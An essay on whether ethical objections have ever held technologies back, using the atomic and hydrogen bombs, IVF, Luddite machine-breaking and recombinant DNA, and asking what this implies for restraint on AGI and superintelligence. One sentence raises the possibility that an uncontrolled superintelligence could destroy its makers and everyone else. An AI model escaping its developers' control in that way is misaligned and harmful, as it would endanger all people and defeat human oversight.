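# Whether ethical objections have held technologies back, and what that implies for restraint on artificial general intelligence

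## What does it mean for ethics to constrain a technology?

Individual scientists, companies, professions and states exercise restraint when they could pursue a technology but decide to delay it, limit it or leave it undeveloped. The subject has drawn more attention as AI companies have set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, because some people think that nobody should build it, or at least not yet. A common reply is that someone will build it anyway, since ethics has never stopped a useful technology.

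Technology writer Kevin Kelly gave that reply some historical backing in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*. Kelly found about 40 large-scale prohibitions in the past thousand years, counting only official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. Most lasted little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete. Kelly concludes that prohibitions in effect only postpone technologies, and that this is equally true of technologies people think are morally wrong.

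Some of these figures are uncertain. Kelly says the shoguns of Japan outlawed the gun for a century, while Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, puts the same ban at 250 years in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Kelly also says Ming China forbade ships of exploration for three centuries, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable. If Kelly's figures are right, Japan held the gun back for a century, and whether that counts as "stopping" it depends on how long a stop has to last.

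On some versions of the claim, ethics constrains a technology only if the restraint lasts forever. Sandberg quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. No historical case could refute this, because a technology that nobody has built may still be built later. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, accept that delay or regulation may work and deny only that humanity can forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, argues the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listing valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has drastically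 slowed. The two sides could agree on nearly every fact in that list and still disagree about whether ethics stops technologies.

### A scale of outcomes

It helps to ask how far an objection moved the outcome. The possibilities run from nothing at all to a technology that nobody develops.

- No effect: between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945, scientists who saw that a bomb was possible made various efforts to control or prevent it, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts, and the bomb arrived anyway.
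- Changed method: HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the product, a case that Chappidi and Singh (2026) describe in *To Build or Not to Build?*
- Limited use: in 1996 the US Congress barred federal funds from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, while, as Sandberg notes, private and state money kept the field going.
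- Delay: researchers ran the first covid vaccine trial that deliberately infected volunteers only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*
- No deployment: in 1995 states agreed on a ban on lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used one on the battlefield.
- No development: most countries condemned and banned the cloning of human beings after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and nobody has developed it into a working practice.

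One technology can pass through several of these forms of constraint. The early researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) organised a moratorium, an agreed halt for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. They then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments, so a delay became a change of method. A constraint may also apply only in some places. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Abandoned programmes can also be revived. Malta dropped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh came across so many of these revivals that they excluded many apparent abandonments from their count.

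Writers differ over how broadly to define restraint. Maas uses the word only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, at least from deployment. That is close to relinquishment, the strongest form of restraint, which means giving a technology up for good. The computer scientist Bill Joy urged relinquishment in 2000 for the technologies he thought too dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) also includes slowing AI development or steering it toward safer methods, because a government needs largely the same means of monitoring AI chips and training to slow or steer AI as to halt it. The broader definition is better for testing the claim about ethics, because the narrow one would exclude a thirty-year delay, which may be all that the people asking for a delay want.

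### Telling ethics apart from other causes

An ethical concern is an objection based on wrongs or harms to others. Many technologies go unbuilt for other reasons. Maas mentions mechanised sawmills, which England seems not to have built for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Infeasibility, cost and danger to the developer are especially easy to mistake for ethical concerns.

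Technical infeasibility probably explains part of the restraint on weather weapons. A 1977 convention prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification, and Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But Sandberg says that cloud seeding in Vietnam was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has achieved militarily useful weather control since. If so, the states that signed the convention gave up very little.

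Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model, after critics objected that it spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the expense of maintaining it, so it is unclear how much the objections mattered. Weak demand raises a similar doubt about the cloning example above. Sandberg thinks the ban succeeded simply because very few people want to clone themselves. Matthew Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample to their own view, but discount it because any competitive advantage would take decades to arrive. These are fair points, but they can become circular. If people may reclassify every abandoned technology as one that was never useful, the claim that ethics has never stopped a *useful* technology becomes true by definition. It is fairer to judge usefulness by what the actor expected to gain at the time.

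Avoiding a technology because it endangers its developer is ordinary caution. Maas reports that worries about risk, together with cost, ended the development of nuclear-powered aircraft. A flying reactor endangers both its crew and the people below, but only the danger to the people below is an ethical concern.

As that case suggests, motives are usually mixed, and the surviving records distort how much each one mattered. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and found ethical concerns among the contributing factors in 81. They also surveyed practitioners about 17 cases from their own work, including five systems that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but hadn't. Ethical concerns appeared in 3 of the 17, while trouble in development itself, such as poor data or weak performance,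 appeared in 14. Neither figure measures how much ethical concerns influence decisions to abandon systems. Systems enter the repository because somebody complained about them, and developers had already deployed 85% of the 91 before abandoning them. The survey is tiny, and its respondents volunteered. Still, the gap is wide enough that the public record alone should not be used to determine why a system was abandoned.

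Maas describes a bias that works the other way. People readily remember weapons that escaped control, while designs that nobody built remain obscure, and an observer who comes across one tends to assume that it could never have worked. Anyone who counts cases may therefore find too few instances of restraint and give ethics too much credit for the well-publicised ones.

### The counterfactual test

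An ethical objection constrained a technology if the actor would have gone ahead without that objection. If the project would have ended anyway, something else explains why it stopped.

Ethical objections often reach a developer as financial costs. A company may drop a product because of the cost of complying with privacy law, and its managers may never think about ethics, yet the law exists because other people thought certain uses of personal data were wrong. Applying the test therefore means removing the objection along with the laws, lawsuits and bad publicity it caused. Two causes may also each have been sufficient. If hosting costs alone would have ended Alpaca, the misinformation complaint fails the test, even if the complaint would also have ended Alpaca when money was plentiful. A failed test shows that an objection made no difference in that case, but not that it was too weak to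 make a difference in other circumstances.

Each case raises two questions: whether the objection changed what the actor did, and whether that changed what the world got. A scientist who quits out of conscience passes the test as an individual, but the technology may still arrive on schedule. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, left Google in 2023 with ethical worries about the technology and offered what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Silk 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). In Obsolete's *human level ai is not inevitable*, Garrison Lovely reports the same reasoning inside AI companies, along with the claim that somebody else would be less responsible. Lovely answers that no technology is inevitable.

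### Resisted technological temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter version of the test. It collects cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This definition excludes technologies that nobody wanted and decisions made out of self-interested caution.

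The project excludes self-interest, even though a technology abandoned from fear is as absent as one abandoned from conscience, because it is trying to find out when something other than a larger incentive can outweigh a large one. A manufacturer that shelves a product because it would bankrupt the firm had no incentive, on balance, to build it. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid almost entirely without any agreement or moral effort, simply because they generally know it is a bad idea. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has a separate list of cases in which someone passed up an apparent gain for other reasons. That list includes the "AI winters", the slumps in the field's funding and prestige.

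AI Impacts' definition includes risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. A drug company may be quite sure that infecting healthy volunteers is acceptable and still hold back because an ethics board disagrees. Under this definition, the company has resisted a temptation even though it had no ethical objection of its own.

In practice, the hard part is establishing the value. AI Impacts has investigated three cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that infect volunteers) and puts the gains at stake in the hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. It is unsure how much of that any single actor could have kept, a share called the value capture. This matters for the counterfactual test because a company that could not have collected the money might have stayed out even if nobody had objected. AI Impacts regards this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt its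 own examples.

### AGI and superintelligence

AGI needs a firmer definition before anyone can ask whether restraint on it is possible. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a measurable one, under which an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning and long-term memory, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. It explicitly compares AI with one educated person rather than with the combined skills of all educated people.

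A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive domains. People increasingly conflate it with AGI, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Musser distinguishes them by treating generality and level of intelligence as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI has broad ability at about the human level, and superintelligence has the same breadth at a far higher level.

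In late 2026 the best systems are close enough to AGI that informed people disagree about whether it has arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rates Anthropic's newest model as "almost" AGI, often expert but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. AI has also helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

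Under the looser definitions, AGI already exists, so restraint could only mean limiting how people use it and how much further they develop it. Superintelligence has not been built, so restraint could still range from limiting its use to never building it.

Three questions remain: what happened when people raised ethical objections to earlier technologies, whether AI resembles the cases in which restraint held or those in which it failed, and whether superintelligence changes the reasons for restraint. The last question arises because a superintelligent machine that its makers could not control might destroy them along with everyone else. Grace argues that such a machine would be useless, and that no deep economic force would push anyone to build it if the people in charge understood what it would do.

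## Where did ethical objections fail to stop a technology?

The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, in vitro fertilisation and the textile machinery of the early nineteenth century all went ahead despite serious ethical objections. These four cases were chosen because the objectors lost, so they can show what defeated the objectors but not how often objectors lose.

### The atomic bomb

Most of the scientists who pushed for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared a German one. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had the idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, at first tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, but he had limited success, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged the US government to act. At that point, Szilard and other refugees from Nazism thought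 building the bomb was the ethical choice.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, joined for the same reason and left when it no longer applied. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year it became evident that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. Before he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of spying, conceded that it was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

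No other scientist left on those grounds, partly because the Allies learned only gradually that there was no German bomb. Wellerstein (2015) traces this process in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was going nowhere. Groves replied that he couldn't accept this while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists inspecting captured German laboratories, concluded in November that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the spring of 1945. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty suited him, since even a remote chance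 of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Earlier certainty about Germany might not have changed much. The scientists had been working against Germany, but the people running the project already had another target in mind and did not need that motive to continue. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes a meeting of senior planners on 5 May 1943. They thought the first bomb would be best used against the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani calls the discussion a blue-sky exercise, but found no sign of any plan to use the bomb on Germany. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed to hear about the meeting half a century later.

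Their superiors also had a lot of money to account for. Members of Congress were demanding an investigation of a secret project that had used scarce wartime resources and produced nothing visible. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded, nobody would investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". A project can easily continue after its original purpose is gone if stopping it would end the careers of the people in charge.

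Rotblat heard several reasons from scientists for staying on the bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought all these scientists were a minority, and that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work.

By the summer of 1945 the objections had shifted from building the bomb to using it. On 11 June a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons. Without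 an agreement, the committee expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Much of its case appealed to American self-interest. It argued that even a reader who thought international control hopeless should want to delay the race, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", because the United States could use the time to widen its lead.

The decision formally belonged to President Truman, who relied on the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators chaired by Stimson. On 31 May the committee had already discussed a demonstration of the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, members feared that the bomb might be a dud, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. After the Chicago scientists protested, the committee's four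 scientific advisers reconsidered the question. On 16 June they answered in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Five days later the Interim Committee agreed.

Szilard tried again with a petition to Truman. He sent colleagues a draft on 4 July, describing it as "based on purely moral considerations". The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder than his first drafts. In it, he and 69 co-signers conceded that atomic attacks might be effective, but asked Truman not to order them unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused.

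Truman never saw the petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that Groves insisted it go through official channels. It passed slowly from one administrator to the next until it reached Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Stimson then filed it. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Oppenheimer was one of the four advisers who had just recommended military use.

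It's unclear what Truman would have done with the petition, partly because it's unclear how much he had decided. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarises the book's argument that Truman inherited a self-sustaining project and mostly left it alone. Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, thinks Truman probably took Hiroshima for a military base and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop and told his cabinet of his horror at killing "all those kids". This reading of his state of mind is inferred from scattered records, but if it is right, his first informed decision about the bomb was to hold back.

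Stimson restrained the bombing in one way. The planners had ranked Kyoto, Japan's old cultural capital, as the best target, and he removed it from the list. He made the same sort of appeal as the Chicago scientists, in the same weeks, but he succeeded because he was the secretary of war. Nagasaki replaced Kyoto on the list, so even his success only moved the destruction to another city.

The scientists' objections had more effect after the war than during it. They fed into the unsuccessful American proposal of 1946 for international control. Truman's revulsion probably mattered more. He kept the weapons out of military hands for most of his presidency, and Wellerstein gives him some of the credit for why nobody has used one in war since 1945. The Chicago committee also guessed correctly that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union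 tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### The hydrogen bomb

That Soviet test started the argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the objectors had the official standing that Szilard had lacked. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, was a panel of eminent scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The commission asked whether to begin an all-out effort on the "Super", a weapon in which an atomic bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. On 30 October 1949, all eight committee members present advised against such an effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

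Some of their reasons were technical. No experiment short of a full test could show whether a design worked, and the members weren't sure that the Super would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. But they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. The same report recommended expanding the production of fissionable material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. They objected to the Super because adding cheap deuterium could make it as large as anyone liked, and a weapon that large was useful mainly for killing the population of a city.

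The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the country to renounce the Super unconditionally, writing, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, that American work on it wouldn't deter the Soviets from developing their own, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with its existing atomic bombs. They also argued that by declining to build it, the country could set an example that put some limit on total war.

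The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors because nobody could perfect the bomb without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

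Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, a history based on the participants' papers, find weaknesses in both positions. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one, yet they also said that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. The members also didn't explain why they now opposed a weapon whose slow development the committee had accepted since 1947. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both recommended work on it in 1944, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. The commissioner Lewis Strauss, one of their opponents, pointed out in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive) that scientists had also described the atomic bomb as a weapon of unprecedented destruction, and that some of the committee's members had sat on the scientific panel of June 1945.

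The better replies to the moral objection addressed the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, rather than the people objecting to it. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked Truman what moral difference there was between a Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and the 143 atomic bombs that could do the same. Lee DuBridge, one of the six in the majority that opposed building it, answered this kind of argument by saying that if the atomic bomb had already damaged the country's moral standing, the country should repair that standing, not damage it further. The military chiefs said it would be intolerable for the Soviets to have the weapon and the United States not to.

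Strauss put that last point to Henry Smyth, the physicist on the commission, in a series of written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build a Super and might well try to. Strauss asked whether the United States could then risk not having one. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and he asked in return whether the country could risk the international situation it was helping to create. His answer was honest, but it gave the president little help in deciding.

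The commission divided three to two against proceeding. Its chairman sent Truman the commissioners' separate views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), and these were closer together than the vote suggests. Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two in the minority, wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb only if that failed or looked hopeless. Smyth, who had voted against proceeding, also wanted new negotiations. So did about half the public, in a poll taken around the time of the decision. Fermi and Rabi's idea of asking the Soviets first therefore had supporters on both sides of the question, but the government never made the offer.

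Truman asked a committee of three whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal opposed it, the secretary of defense favoured it, and the third member was Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Oppenheimer tried to persuade Acheson to oppose it but failed. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Acheson asked an associate. On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead, and Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. Truman told the public in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

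Many of the bomb's opponents blamed their defeat on secrecy, since Truman had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public. Their complaint about how he reached the decision was fair, but openness probably would not have changed it. Members of the House of Representatives cheered the announcement, and the same poll found 73% in favour of the bomb and 18% against. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's leanings, his worries about Congress and his trust in Acheson.

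The United States tested its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true counterpart to the American weapon in November 1955. Whether American restraint would have prevented any of this is still in dispute. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought the American stock of atomic bombs would have kept the United States safe even if the Soviets had got the Super first. But Andrei Sakharov, who began work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and later became the country's best-known dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. York and Sakharov could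 both be right, since waiting may have been safe for the United States and still have had no influence on Soviet decisions.

The objection changed little beyond delaying the decision by three months. Some of the objectors also lost their conviction in 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a far better design, which Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, a government lawyer read the majority's "never be produced" back to him. He admitted, in a reply printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the sentence opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. He lost his clearance, and any scientist thinking of giving similar advice could see the risk.

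### In vitro fertilisation

Research on fertilising human eggs outside the body was neither secret nor driven by an enemy, and objectors controlled its usual source of funding. In 1969, Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester, reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. They hoped to help women with blocked fallopian tubes have children. In 1971 they asked Britain's Medical Research Council for long-term support, and it turned them down.

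The most careful objection to in vitro fertilization at the time came from Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, and Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who wrote on medical ethics. They argued that the procedure was an experiment on the child it would produce. The child couldn't consent to the risk of being born damaged, and nobody could measure that risk without producing some children. Animal tests could reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, so on this view the first attempt could not be ethical. Other critics objected to the loss of embryos or to separating conception from sex, or feared that genetic selection of children would follow.

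The council's reasons were more mixed, according to a 2010 study of its files by the historian of medicine Nick Hopwood, the biologist Martin Johnson and two colleagues. The referees feared abnormal babies and wanted experiments on monkeys or apes first. They also gave infertility a low priority at a time of worry about overpopulation, had doubts about the clinical facilities in Cambridge, and disliked how often Edwards and Steptoe appeared in the press. Because they saw the work as pure experiment rather than a possible treatment, they demanded more proof of safety than they would have for a therapy.

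Refusing to fund a technology restrains it much less than banning it. Edwards, Steptoe and Jean Purdy continued their work in a small hospital near Oldham, largely with private money, and on 25 July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy daughter, Louise. In a Gallup poll taken within weeks, Americans favoured IVF by 60% to 28%. The Medical Research Council kept to its policy of refusing funds for eight years, then gave the work enthusiastic support after two healthy births.

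Two healthy IVF babies were poor evidence about the rate of birth defects, but they gave the public a real example, an ordinary baby with delighted parents, to weigh against a hypothetical harm. Better evidence came later and was mostly reassuring. Well over ten million children have now been born through IVF, and more than half a million are born this way each year. The disaster that critics feared did not occur, although these children are somewhat more likely to be born early or underweight, partly because doctors used to transfer several embryos at once and partly because of whatever made their parents infertile.

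So the objection may have been wrong, at least in the form that Ramsey and Kass gave it. They overestimated the risk. Their principle also has a problem, because a child conceived in a dish would not otherwise have existed. It is therefore hard to say that the procedure wronged that child, unless its life was so bad that it would have been better never to live it. There was also an ethical case for the procedure, since infertile couples badly wanted children and the refusal of funds made them wait. In vitro fertilisation counts as a defeat for ethics only if the critics had the better moral argument, and few people now think they did.

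The objection about embryos is different because it doesn't depend on how the children turn out, and the Catholic Church still holds it. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics suspended treatment. Less than three weeks later, the state's legislature, which is strongly opposed to abortion, gave the clinics legal immunity. Most of those legislators had probably not changed their minds about embryos, but they had heard from patients.

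Critics did change how IVF clinics and laboratories work. In Britain, a 1990 act set up a licensing authority and forbids growing embryos in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. The US federal government did not fund the field, which left it with less say over the technology. American clinics grew anyway, on private fees and with comparatively little oversight.

### Labour-displacing textile machinery

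The English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816 objected to a harm they were already suffering. They called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed, and they worked in three trades. In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, stocking knitters smashed knitting frames. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing machines that replaced them. In Lancashire, machine-breakers attacked steam-powered looms.

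Few of them objected to machinery as such. Knitters had used the stocking frame for two centuries. They broke the frames of employers who cut wages, hired workers without an apprenticeship, or made shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth, and they often spared the frames of a neighbour who paid the customary rate. A threatening letter of 1812 demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". They claimed that a man who had served his apprenticeship had a moral right to live by his trade, and that an employer who took that living away for profit wronged him.

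English law had long supported this view in part. A statute from the 1550s banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on cloth, and an Elizabethan act regulated apprenticeship and wages. The croppers spent years and much money petitioning Parliament to enforce these rules, but Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. Workers had no vote and trade unions were illegal, so by 1811 they had few lawful ways left to object.

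The government treated the movement as an insurrection. It sent about 12,000 troops into the affected counties, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out was more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, over the protests of Lord Byron, whose first speech in the House of Lords described the hunger he had seen in Nottinghamshire. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The House of Commons passed a bill that would have met some of the knitters' complaints about fraud and poor-quality work, but the Lords rejected it. Parliament then repealed the Elizabethan rules on wages and apprenticeship.

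The machine-breakers won some small gains. Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot", and in parts of Nottinghamshire it raised wages for a time. After a raid on his Loughborough factory in 1816, the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat moved his business to Devon and kept making lace by machine. The croppers' trade disappeared within a generation. Britain had about 250,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by mid-century.

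Unlike the forecasts about in vitro fertilisation, the croppers' warning that machinery would ruin them was largely correct. People now use "Luddite" for somebody who is wrong about technology, because machinery made later generations richer, but the croppers had never denied that it would. Other workers didn't benefit quickly either. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. A government could have allowed the machines and compensated the croppers, but nobody seriously offered compensation.

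### What defeated the objectors

Fear of a rival, the usual explanation for why ethical objections fail, fits only one of the four cases well: the hydrogen bomb, where it decided the argument. It also started the atomic bomb project, but work continued after the rival had dropped out, which suggests that by 1944 the project had other motives. IVF was developed in Oldham without pressure from a foreign enemy. English mill owners did fear being undersold, but that was ordinary commercial competition, and Parliament could have restrained all of them at once if it had been willing to enforce its own statutes.

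The objectors' lack of authority explains more. Stimson's success over Kyoto and Szilard's failure with the petition are a fair comparison, because the project and month were nearly the same and the objectors differed mainly in rank. But official standing wasn't enough on its own. Oppenheimer's committee had a statutory right to give advice, but Truman was free to ignore it. The Medical Research Council controlled its own budget but not a private donor's. The objectors in these four cases never controlled every route by which the technology could go ahead.

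Momentum mattered most for the atomic bomb, where the scientists objected only after the government had spent the money and chosen the targets. But early objections can fail too. The General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb before there was a large programme to build it, and the government overruled the committee.

Benefits overcame objections in very different ways. The birth of a healthy baby through IVF was evidence against the people who had predicted a damaged one. Cheap cloth did not answer the croppers' objection, because the people who wore it were not the people who had lost their work. The state sided with the wearers, who were the larger group. The hydrogen bomb had no peaceful use, and the public approved of it nearly three years before anyone had shown that it would work, when the only benefit on offer was not being behind the Soviets.

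## Where have ethical objections held a civilian technology back?

Ethical objections have had more effect on several civilian technologies. They changed how laboratories did gene splicing, and nobody has yet cloned a human being. Like the four defeats, these cases were chosen because of how they turned out.

### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a training course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, copied frog genes inside *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial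 Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it was much less likely to alarm anyone. The objection stopped an experiment that Mertz would otherwise have pursued, since she had a plan and most of the tools, but its main effect on other researchers' work was to change which genes they copied first.

Morrow's experiment suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene, including dangerous ones. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One type gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. No law backed the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

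The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced most of it with rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that every experiment should include containment in its design and that the containment should match the estimated risk. They continued to prohibit a few experiments. The meeting dealt only with safety, an objection that better laboratory practice could answer. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by excluding the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they left him out.

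The incentive to go ahead was strong. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* predicted that the techniques would revolutionise molecular biology. Cohen and Boyer signed the 1974 letter. Four months later, Stanford applied for a patent on their method, which eventually earned the two universities about $255 million.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar rules into guidelines for the institutions it funded. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF broke them by cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach, kept working with the clones for a while, and eventually destroyed them. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so Boyer's new company, Genentech,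 paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan", which is unusually direct evidence of what would have happened without it. Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978.

By then the NIH was preparing to loosen the rules, and it finished revising them that December. Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, describes the slow process in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that in January 1980 the agency lowered containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. The agency later relaxed the rules much further.

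Yi stresses commercial pressure as a reason for the relaxation, but the evidence had also changed. Biologists had learned, for instance, that bacteria lack the machinery to use most natural genes from higher organisms. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge the early fears greatly overstated but still count Asilomar as a success. Asilomar probably set the field back by two or three years at most. The guidelines still bind every institution that takes NIH money, so the restraint survives as a routine part of laboratory work.

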